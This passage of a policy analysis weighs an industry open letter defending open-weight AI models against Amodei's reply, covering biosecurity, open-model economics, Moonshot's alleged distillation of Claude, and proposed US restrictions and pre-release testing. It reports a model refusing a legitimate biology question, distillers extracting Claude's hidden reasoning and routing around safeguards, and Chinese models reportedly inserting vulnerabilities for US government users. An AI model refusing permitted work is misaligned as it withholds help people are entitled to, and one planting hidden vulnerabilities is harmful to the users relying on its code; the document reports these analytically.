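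Stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate work. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method of preparing patients' samples so that genetic sequencing can identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All four open models answered, and an expert colleague scored the best of their answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was a single question, but sequencing of this kind is one way doctors might notice a new pathogen. Safeguards also hindered legitimate work at Hugging Face during the break-in there.

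### Whether the cyber argument carries over

Part of the cybersecurity argument does apply to biology. Disease researchers need models that will answer their questions, and open models are sometimes more useful to them than closed ones. But these researchers can often manage with models far too weak to guide someone through making a weapon, just as Hugging Face investigated its break-in with a weaker model than the attackers used.

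The part about repairs does not apply to biology. In software, the model can produce most of the attack and most of the defence, since an exploit and a patch are both code. In biology, both sides have to do physical work, but an attacker may need to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make and deliver enough vaccine for millions of people. Giving both sides the same model does little to correct this imbalance. The signatories would need a separate argument for publishing a model that could help make a pandemic virus, and the letter doesn't contain one.

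Governments also cannot learn from experience as safely with biological misuse as with cyberattacks. Security researchers could watch what happened after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, and if attacks had risen sharply, companies could have patched faster and restored their systems from backups. The first clear proof that an open model had helped make a biological weapon might be an outbreak. The letter's preference for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is therefore much harder to defend in biology than in most other fields.

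Amodei describes a danger from "sufficiently capable" models, and none of this shows that today's open models have reached that point. The trials so far suggest that novices would still usually fail. The evidence gives little support for restricting K3 on biological grounds, but it also gives little support for assuming that K3's successors will be harmless, because the reassuring laboratory trial used models from 2025 and only ten people used K3 in the one trial that tested it.

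A single rule for all open weights would fit these facts badly. A rule that allowed every release could let through a model that is mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology, and one strict enough to stop that model would also block many that are dangerous in neither field. Tse and colleagues instead set separate red lines for biological and cyber threats. If modular training works on large models, it would let a developer handle the two threats separately within one model.

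Separate rules could also make international agreement easier. Governments often want to attack one another's computers, but a pandemic would eventually reach the country that started it. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-made biological weapons for that reason, though he expects it to compete over almost everything else.

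## Whether open weights speed up innovation and competition

Amodei accepts more of the letter's economic argument than of its security argument. Nvidia and its co-signatories make economic claims that form a chain, with each step leading to the next:

1. A company can start from a published model, so it does not have to train its own.
2. It can choose a cheaper model for each task and keep frontier models for hard problems.
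3. Developers, hosting companies and chip makers compete for its custom.
4. Prices fall.
5. More organisations use AI, and for more of their work.

There is good evidence that open models are cheap, but most customers did not take advantage of the low prices in 2025. It is still unclear how much cheap models have widened the use of AI.

### More models, more hosts and lower prices

Some American companies already build on open-weight models. Fortune reports that the start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

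*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measured the wider market with data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. During 2025 the number of available models rose from about 250 to 650, and the number of developers from 43 to 85. Most of the new developers specialised in open models. The number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90, and some models had more than 20 hosts.

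Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Any host can offer the same open model, so a host that charges too much loses customers to the others. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and can more easily keep its price high. But hosts can undercut each other only if they have enough hardware. When Moonshot released K3's weights, most of the first hosts charged the same price as Moonshot.

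Demirer and colleagues also found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. Some of that drop came from better chips and competition among closed developers, and the study does not separate their effects from that of open weights. The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, which suggests that many of them moved to better models instead of paying less.

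### The savings that customers did not take

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and over 95% of the revenue. Closed models cost customers about six times as much as open ones but scored only about 10% better on important benchmarks, and open models usually caught up within three to six months.

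Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which a customer had used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated what customers would have saved by switching, then scaled the result up to the whole market. Their estimate for 2025 was $24.8 billion, or about 70% of all spending. They also estimated that existing users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more for closed ones. By these estimates, most of the potential direct savings from open models in 2025 were unrealized.

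The $24.8 billion is not necessarily wasted, because customers may have good reasons to prefer a closed model, such as reliability, distrust of a foreign developer or the cost of rewriting software. Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate these reasons, and they treat their estimate as the value customers place on everything except price and benchmark scores. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, so small errors in its data become large ones when scaled up. The estimate also leaves out models that people run on their own machines or have fine-tuned, and any benefit from shared knowledge.

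Most companies also did not follow the signatories' advice to match the model to the task. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work.

By mid-2026, open-weight models had risen to 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to the investor Tunguz, who counted only models he could classify as open or closed. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* reports that Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of the platform's usage.

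However, if closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 30.9% of the tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, so the rest of the market has probably moved less toward open models.

Evidence on large American companies is mostly anecdotal. DoorDash's chief technology officer said in July that the company gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, as the letter recommends. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, told Forlini that K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests. But Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Fortune (2026) in June that businesses, especially American ones, did not yet trust Chinese models. These accounts can all be true, since a company may use a Chinese model for routine work and still refuse to give it anything sensitive.

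### One company's choice

Suppose an online retailer uses AI to answer a million customer enquiries a month, and each answer takes 2,000 tokens of output. The table applies the July 2026 prices that Fortune reported and leaves out the charge for input.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost per month | Cost per enquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | $50 | $100,000 | 10 cents |
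| Kimi K3 | $15 | $30,000 | 3 cents |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $8,800 | 0.9 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $1,740 | 0.2 cents |

The retailer would save over $91,000 a month by moving from Fable to GLM-5.2. But if each wrong answer cost it $5 in staff time, and GLM-5.2 got two more answers wrong in every hundred, the mistakes would cost an extra $100,000, more than the saving. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of 1 to 2% "isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more". For this retailer, the difference would be worth the higher price, or nearly so. A company that uses AI to sort its own documents might care much less about an occasional mistake.

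The retailer could also follow the letter's advice and send the hardest tenth of its enquiries to Fable and the rest to GLM-5.2. This would cost $17,920 a month. The retailer would need a reliable way to tell which enquiries are hard, but it could still save money even if it sorted some of them wrongly.

Running K3 itself would make little financial sense for a company of this size. At $5 per chip per hour, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $234,000 a month. Even the smallest workable set-up, with 16 chips, would cost about $58,000 a month, nearly twice what a host would charge for the same answers. A host can charge less because it shares its machines among many customers. The company might still run K3 itself for privacy or control.

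### What stays concentrated

Open weights mainly reduce the power of model developers. The retailer can switch hosts and keep the same model, which it could not do if one developer controlled access. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle compares these hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux and takes on much of the responsibility for keeping it running.

Companies that host open models still need chips and data centres, which few suppliers can provide at scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three major cloud platforms. A customer that moves from a closed model to an open one on the same platform changes its model supplier but still rents computing from the same company.

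The signatories also expect open weights to create competition among chip makers, which is plausible. Cerebras and Groq make their own AI chips and sell access to models running on them. Demirer and colleagues report that such firms typically serve only open models. A new chip maker can download K3 and show customers how fast it runs, without asking the model's developer for permission. But it still has to manufacture the chips in large numbers, which open weights don't make easier.

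### Wider use and a faster frontier

Cheaper models do not necessarily lead to much wider use. Demirer and colleagues compared the daily prices that different hosts charged for the same model. When a host cut its price by 10%, customers bought slightly over 10% more tokens from it. Some of those customers presumably came from other hosts, so total use would have risen by less. This is a short-run result, and people may invent new products after prices have been low for a year or two. A hospital or farm may also need new software and trained staff before it can use a cheap model.

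Open weights can spread existing abilities quickly without improving the best models. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that K3 scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, against 59.9 for Fable 5 and 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 gave many more people access to a model close to the best ones, but it did not surpass them.

Sharing research can still help advance the frontier indirectly. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* describes an April 2026 meeting with three Moonshot engineers. They had built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published design, and one team member searched new research papers every day for ideas. Moonshot later published two of the design changes behind K3, which it says helped make training about 2.5 times as efficient. American laboratories can use those ideas too.

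This is a good argument for publishing research but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a developer can describe a method without releasing the model. The Moonshot engineers thought they were "unlikely" to catch up with the American frontier because they had too little computing power.

### How distillation works

Moonshot may also have saved computing power by training on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. A developer gives many problems to a strong "teacher" model, records its answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. For programming problems, the developer can run the teacher's code and keep only the answers that work. The student learns from solutions that would have taken people or a weaker model far longer to produce.

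The teacher model's reasoning is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original text, partly to make copying harder.

Distillation is often legitimate. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and it expressly allows others to distil R1. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg the company also uses distillation to improve its own models.

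The signatories defend distillation as "a widely used technique" and distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but they do not say what makes an effort unlawful. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who point out that a model's output is not copyrighted, so copyright may not help a closed-model developer much. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is plainly illegal. The hard case is a paying customer who gives a real name but breaks the developer's terms of service by training a rival model. The signatories do not make clear whether this counts as misappropriation.

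The government draws a similar line but emphasises scale and secrecy. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation but treats industrial-scale copying through fraudulent accounts as theft. Amodei agrees with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial measures are the right response, so the two sides disagree less about distillation than their public quarrel over the letter suggests.

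### The accusation against Moonshot

The dispute began before K3. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups, mostly based in China, of such copying.

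Kratsios was much more specific on 22 July, when he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Several AI experts objected that he had not justified the accusation.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." The dates rule out training K3 from the beginning on Fable's answers. They don't rule out distillation, because developers can use another model's answers near the end of training, when a few weeks may be enough. Xian also left out the three days in June when Fable was on sale before Anthropic switched it off.

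China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and called the practice widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, CSET's translation of the ministry's statement.

Colville reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and found signs of training on data from an older Claude model, but not from Fable. Users had also posted screenshots of K3 calling itself Claude, but these are weaker evidence because a model can pick up Claude's name from text that other people posted online.

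In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. According to the report, in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. The report also said that Moonshot saved some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning for training. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, 林 reports.

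Anthropic says Moonshot copied models from its Opus family. It does not say that Moonshot distilled Fable, although it would have had good reason to support the White House's claim if it had found evidence. The public case that K3 is a copy of Fable is therefore weak, although there is fairly strong public evidence, most of it from Anthropic, that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges in the same months to Alibaba, more than six times Moonshot's total, yet no other open model came close to K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index in July. Lambert has argued that even with distillation, Moonshot would have had to do a lot of its own work.

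Open weights have a practical advantage, as the forwarded requests show. A customer of Moonshot's own service could not tell which model had answered, or that the company had sent confidential code to a third party. Someone who downloads K3 and runs it knows that K3 produced the answer. Security testers who use a downloaded copy, as Irregular did, also know which model they are testing.

Distillation can also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that a distilled model does not inherit the safeguards around the original model, and may become better at hacking or biology even when few of the copied exchanges concern those subjects. It also reports that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to models Z.AI judged less well protected. If so, technical defences can make distillation harder, but when only one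 developer has strong defences, the copying mainly shifts to other developers' models.

### Whether copying discourages frontier training

A developer has less reason to spend heavily on training a model if competitors can soon sell something similar for much less. The size of this effect depends largely on how long the developer's lead lasts. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model that will sell for a year. It earns $400 million a month after running costs until a cheap rival appears, and $100 million a month after that.

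| Months before the cheap rival appears | Earnings over the year | Profit after training costs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 | $2.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 1 | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

In this example, which uses invented figures, copying that shortened the developer's lead from six months to three would remove nearly all the profit, and the developer might not train the next model.

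The evidence from 2025 is more reassuring than the example. Open models caught up within three to six months, but closed models still accounted for over 95% of revenue on OpenRouter, so most customers evidently did not leave as soon as a cheaper equivalent appeared. Closed developers also competed strongly with one another, and Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. Rolfes suggested to Fortune that copying could confirm the value of the original, much as some drivers still pay extra for a new car. The 2025 evidence is less reassuring given the shift towards open models in 2026, since customers may become less loyal as they get used to switching.

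Legal competition from open models also reduces a frontier developer's profits, and lower prices for customers are one of the benefits the signatories want. The complaint against covert distillation is that the copier avoids some research costs by breaking the terms on which the developer sold access. Publishing the distilled model's weights then extends the benefit to everyone, including people who did nothing wrong.

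Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot make them equal or better. If he is right, companies that depend on distillation need someone else to keep paying for frontier training. Frontier developers may protect their investment in ways that also hurt honest customers. Anthropic already hides Claude's full reasoning and can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and other developers might reserve their best models for a few trusted buyers.

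### Who gains from each position

Nvidia sells chips that run both open and closed models. If competition lowers the price of models, customers can spend more on the computing needed to run them, which can benefit Nvidia. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, want to depend on it less, including by making their own chips. Companies running open models could replace some of that business.

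Nvidia also has an interest in the dispute over China. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, while Huang wanted America to embrace Chinese AI, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

Other signatories have different reasons to welcome open models. Microsoft can rent out computers to run them. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and Catasta welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese ones. OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Openness also makes Moonshot better known. One of its engineers told Colville that if the company did not release its models for free, "no-one knows who we are".

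Anthropic sells Fable for more than three times the price of K3, so a ban on Chinese models would help its business. Amodei opposes such a ban in his reply, and acknowledges that it would protect American AI companies from competition. But he supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The compulsory safety tests he proposes would apply to Anthropic's models too, though a large laboratory can probably afford them more easily than a small one.

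These interests do not make Nvidia's or Anthropic's arguments false, but they do make a company more likely to leave out unfavorable evidence or describe a doubtful claim as certain. That is a reason to look for data from elsewhere. Even the academic studies have connections to the signatories. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* has four authors, three of whom work at Microsoft or Amazon. Their main finding on usage was still inconvenient for the signatories, because it showed that customers mostly ignored the cheaper open models.

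A company's interests matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. Anyone can compare the prices of K3 and Fable, so it matters little that Nvidia benefits when people notice the gap. Only Anthropic can see the account records behind its count of 23 million exchanges, so that count deserves more caution, at least until Anthropic lets an independent investigator examine the records.

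## Which restrictions would be premature

The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", which implies that some restrictions would be timely. Their arguments work well against a ban on open weights. But in 2026 officials and experts discussed at least nine narrower measures, from public notices to mandatory tests, most of which would leave open models legal.

### How much evidence to wait for

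The letter's one guide to timing is its preference for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard depends on what counts as a demonstration. If a controlled experiment is enough, GLM-5.3 met it when a researcher at Epoch AI used the model to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

If the standard requires real victims, there may now be some. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites public reports of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the attacker may have used the company's own service, and might have succeeded with another tool. A government that waited for proof that no other tool would have worked might never get it, because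 nobody can repeat the break-ins without the model.

The case for acting earlier is that nobody can recall published weights, so evidence that arrives after a release can only improve the next decision. In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei says that testing before release should settle whether open models add risk, and he does not want anyone to assume the answer. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman interviewed Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who expects a very damaging AI-driven cyberattack or accident within a year and wants rules in place before then.

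The effects of a rule can also be hard to undo. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak protection, while foreign competitors could offer something better. The government lifted most of the limits in 2000, but much software went on supporting the weak "export-grade" ciphers, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers to use them.

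The losses from an overly strict rule are also hard to see. Victims of a cyberattack know what they lost, but nobody can name a company that was never started because a model was unavailable. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious, since an official who lets a dangerous model through may lose their job, while one who blocks a harmless model will probably never hear about it.

Still, a bad rule is easier to reverse than a bad release, because Congress can write a rule that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it, and developers have no way to make published weights expire.

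How long a check takes may matter more than whether there is one. Suppose a new open model would be worth $10 million a month to its users for two years, and a dangerous model would also cause $1 billion of damage. Suppose the test catches four out of five dangerous models and never fails a harmless one. The table shows the expected net benefit in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Publish now | Test for two weeks first | Test for three months first |
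|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 231 | 206 |
| 1 in 20 | 190 | 216 | 192 |
| 1 in 10 | 140 | 196 | 173 |

With these invented figures, a two-week test is barely worthwhile if one model in 100 is dangerous. A three-month test does more harm than good at that rate, and its harms and benefits are about equal at one in 20. The calculation assumes that no similar model is already public. If one is, blocking the new release prevents little of the damage, and the delay is mostly harmful.

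Waiting carries a different risk if the worry is dependence on Chinese suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

DoorDash told the investigators that replacing one Chinese model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Most companies can probably change models more cheaply than a carrier can replace the radios on its towers. But as the committees point out, finding every product that contains a particular model may be harder than finding the radios.

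### How the proposed ban receded

The measures that worried the industry in July concerned Chinese models, and McGuire told Froman that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such. *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, says the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated the options for weeks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

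On the day the letter came out, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. Instead it backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive.

The New York Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. That report doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's statement that Anthropic never sought a ban on open weights, since the measures he publicly supports would restrict Chinese developers.

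In August the White House settled on a framework for testing advanced models, under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for the government to review, on agreed security terms, before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once their developers have released them. The government therefore had no such procedure for open models, which, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

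On 20 November, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials had still "stopped short" of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. The table shows the position at the start of December.

| Measure | Main aim | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklisting of Chinese developers | Punish copying and cut off American technology | Z.AI was already on the list; no known additions over distillation |
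| Liability or bans for US hosts | Keep Chinese models off American servers | Officials considered both, then backed off |
| Procurement bans | Protect government and critical infrastructure | House committees recommended broad ones in November |
| Public disclosure | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Export controls on weights | Keep strong models from foreign users | None on published weights |
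| Chip controls | Slow the training of Chinese models | In force, and tighter since 16 November |
| Action against distillation | Stop covert copying | Technical defences and threats of sanctions, but no comprehensive federal policy |
| Mandatory testing | Find dangers before release | No federal requirement; a voluntary framework for closed models |
| Staged release | Give defenders time | Voluntary; Z.AI did it in August |

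### Measures against Chinese models

Amodei objects that a ban on business use would not stop criminals, but McGuire wants one for a different reason, to keep Chinese models from inserting vulnerabilities into the software that American companies run and sell. AI models increasingly write that software, and he cites evidence that Chinese models are more likely to insert vulnerabilities for users they identify as US government employees. A company could retrain the model, but it could not be sure that the retraining had worked. A ban on business use would address this danger, but crudely, because it would treat a model that sorts restaurant menus like one that writes code for a power grid.

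In his interview with Froman, McGuire proposes rules against doing business with Chinese developers and against hosting their models on American clouds. He would also bar anyone in the world from running the models on American AI chips, but would not punish individuals who download them. The chip rule might raise costs for attackers as well as honest users, because attackers rent chips too. It would be hard to enforce, since a chip maker usually cannot see what its customers run, and a rental company would have to inspect its customers' work to find out.

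A trade blacklist would reduce the use of Chinese models less than its reputation suggests. The Commerce Department's Entity List stops companies from sending American technology to a listed firm without a licence, but it does not by itself forbid Americans from using a file the firm has published. Z.AI was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3. Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, IANS reports, so a blacklist would have had no payments to stop. A listing could still make it harder for a developer to get chips, and might worry lawyers at cautious companies. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that such pressure was "slower and more durable" than a ban.

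In 2025, officials also considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No careful host could give that guarantee, because nobody can yet prove that a large model contains no backdoor. The order would therefore have effectively banned hosting, though companies could still have run the models on their own machines. It could also have pushed customers towards foreign hosts that filter nothing. If hosts were liable only for ignoring signs of misuse, they could still offer the models and would have a reason to monitor their customers.

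Procurement bans are easier to justify because a government, like any other customer, can choose its suppliers without first proving that one of them has done harm. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In October, Zhou already counted procurement bans among Washington's measures.

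The government has trouble knowing which AI models are in the products it buys. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations. Contractors may not know either, because they can't always tell from a finished product which model it came from. The committees therefore also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product.

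The disclosure plan reported in November would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it, but AsiaOne reports that it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. It would be cheap and easy to apply to well-known companies, but customers would learn little from the notices. Thomson Reuters told reporters that it had "substantially retrained" Alibaba's Qwen and ran the model entirely on its own infrastructure. A bare notice would put Thomson Reuters in the same category as a company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China. Customers would learn more from a statement of where their data goes and how the company has tested the model.

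Congress has considered a milder version, a bill that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Helping American developers in this way is consistent with Nvidia's letter, and several signatories would benefit.

### Whether rules drive innovation overseas

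The warning about driving innovation overseas needs some explanation because many of the leading open-weight models are already Chinese. Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter in October, according to AsiaOne. American law had not pushed open-weight development abroad, since the United States had no general restriction on publishing weights, and OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed by choice.

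The warning is most convincing against a rule that stops American developers from publishing models no stronger than the Chinese ones. Customers abroad would get their models from someone else, as they did with encryption in the 1990s. The warning is less convincing against a ban on using Chinese models, because the developers of those models are already overseas. Such a ban would mainly hurt American companies that build on those models, as Cursor did with Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. A ban might help American developers fill that gap, but their customers would pay more in the meantime.

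Rules on closed models can also send customers to China. Kitson (2026) repeated this warning from CNBC in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, after the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that leaving open models out of the August framework could help Chinese developers. If he is right, exempting open models from testing may help foreign competitors more than testing them would.

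China's experience is some evidence against the claim that any compulsory check before release drives developers away. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, anyone who wants to offer an AI model to the public there must first submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content controls. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI approached the frontier under that system. The comparison is limited because the screening is not designed to find dangerous hacking ability, and a test for that might take longer.

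Beijing may eventually restrict the supply of Chinese open-weight models itself. Uren mentions reports in July that it was considering export controls on new ones, and thinks it will become uncomfortable with releasing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. American companies could keep the copies they had, but would have to look elsewhere for newer models.

### Chips, copying and exports

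Two of Amodei's three proposals, chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, mainly address his fear that an authoritarian government could build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. That danger has little to do with whether the developer publishes the weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

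He defends chip controls by arguing that better models require more computing power and that China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so it cannot train models stronger than America's without American chips. He adds that the controls would indirectly reduce misuse, because developers beyond the reach of American law would train fewer powerful models.

One way around the existing controls is to rent American chips in another country. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on restricted chips in Thailand. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access, described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China and Russia must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil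 also face additional case-by-case licensing. A determined buyer may still hide behind a front company, and the rule cannot affect models already trained and published.

The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. ABC News reports that he was facing scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. His resignation does not affect whether the letter's arguments are sound.

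The signatories' case for open weights does not apply directly to chip controls, which leave everyone free to download and publish models. But if the controls slow Moonshot and Z.AI, American start-ups, which the letter is meant to help, will get fewer strong free models.

The signatories and Amodei already agree on targeted legal remedies for distillation, but good ones are hard to find. Just Security suggests that an American developer complain to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude products that infringe intellectual property. This may not work for weights, because people download them over the internet, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not cover files sent electronically.

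Technical defences may achieve more. Zhou reports that Anthropic now prevents users from altering a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning, and has separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop illicit distillation completely, so he would focus on computing power, which Chinese developers still need for the parts of training that copying cannot replace.

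Export controls on weights work well only while the developer controls access, as Anthropic did in June. A January 2025 Biden administration rule covered the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

A government could instead treat publication as an export and require a licence for it. Requiring one for American models no stronger than K3 would prevent little harm, and the signatories' objections would be persuasive. But if a model were far more capable than any public one, a licence requirement would be one of the few controls that take effect in time, and the letter's economic claims, which mostly concern cheaper models, would matter less.

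### Testing before release

Amodei's third proposal is mandatory testing that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model's own tendency to behave dangerously. He notes that recent industry proposals would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

An article in Just Security proposes making testing a condition of access to the American market. Any model that passed could enter, but it would lose access if later tests revealed a flaw. The possible testers it considers include an industry body under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and a network of auditors run by CAISI. The same standard would apply to all models, American or Chinese, so officials could not easily use safety as an excuse to protect American companies.

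But denying market access would put little pressure on a developer that gives its model away, because it would lose little revenue if its American users pay it nothing. Moonshot might care more, since K3's licence requires large hosts to sign commercial agreements with it. Moonshot could still publish the weights of its next model without submitting it, and criminals would use it anyway, so Amodei's objection to banning business use applies here too.

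Compulsory testing would therefore work much better on American developers than on Chinese ones, unless China adopted it too. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. Just Security suggests a neutral international agency whose assessments all governments would respect. No such agency exists, and until one does, American developers would face a delay that their Chinese competitors could avoid. A delay of a few weeks would be a modest disadvantage, but a delay of a year would make the signatories' warning about innovation much stronger.

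Governments can at least test foreign models without the developer's permission. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.AI released the weights, and found that the model's safeguards let users get help developing exploits. The British and American institutes could publish their first results on K3 four days before the weights came out because Moonshot was already selling access. Such early results cannot stop a Chinese release, but they can warn defenders before it happens.

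A test can also miss capabilities that a model could gain from further training. Z.AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from later training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. A well-funded attacker could in principle have given the published GLM-5.2 similar training, so a test of that model as released would have understated what its weights made possible. This is a good reason for the worst-case tests that Tse and colleagues recommend.

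Testing could become a ban in effect. If officials kept the pass mark secret or could delay a result indefinitely, developers could not know whether a model was worth training. Published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. The White House set a poor precedent when it decided not to publish its August framework.

These are objections to bad testing, and none of the letter's seven claims opposes testing itself. Anyone could still download a model that passed, so start-ups would keep the low prices and hospitals would keep control of their data. The signatories also ask for public investment in evaluation methods. An industry letter quoted by Just Security called for American companies to keep their access to foreign open models "with proportionate safeguards". In the open letter, only the phrase "real and demonstrated harms" counts against testing,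 since a test before release looks for harm that has not yet happened. A strict reading of the phrase would rule out compulsory tests even for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and it seems unlikely that all 270 signatories meant that.

### What Z.AI did with GLM-5.3

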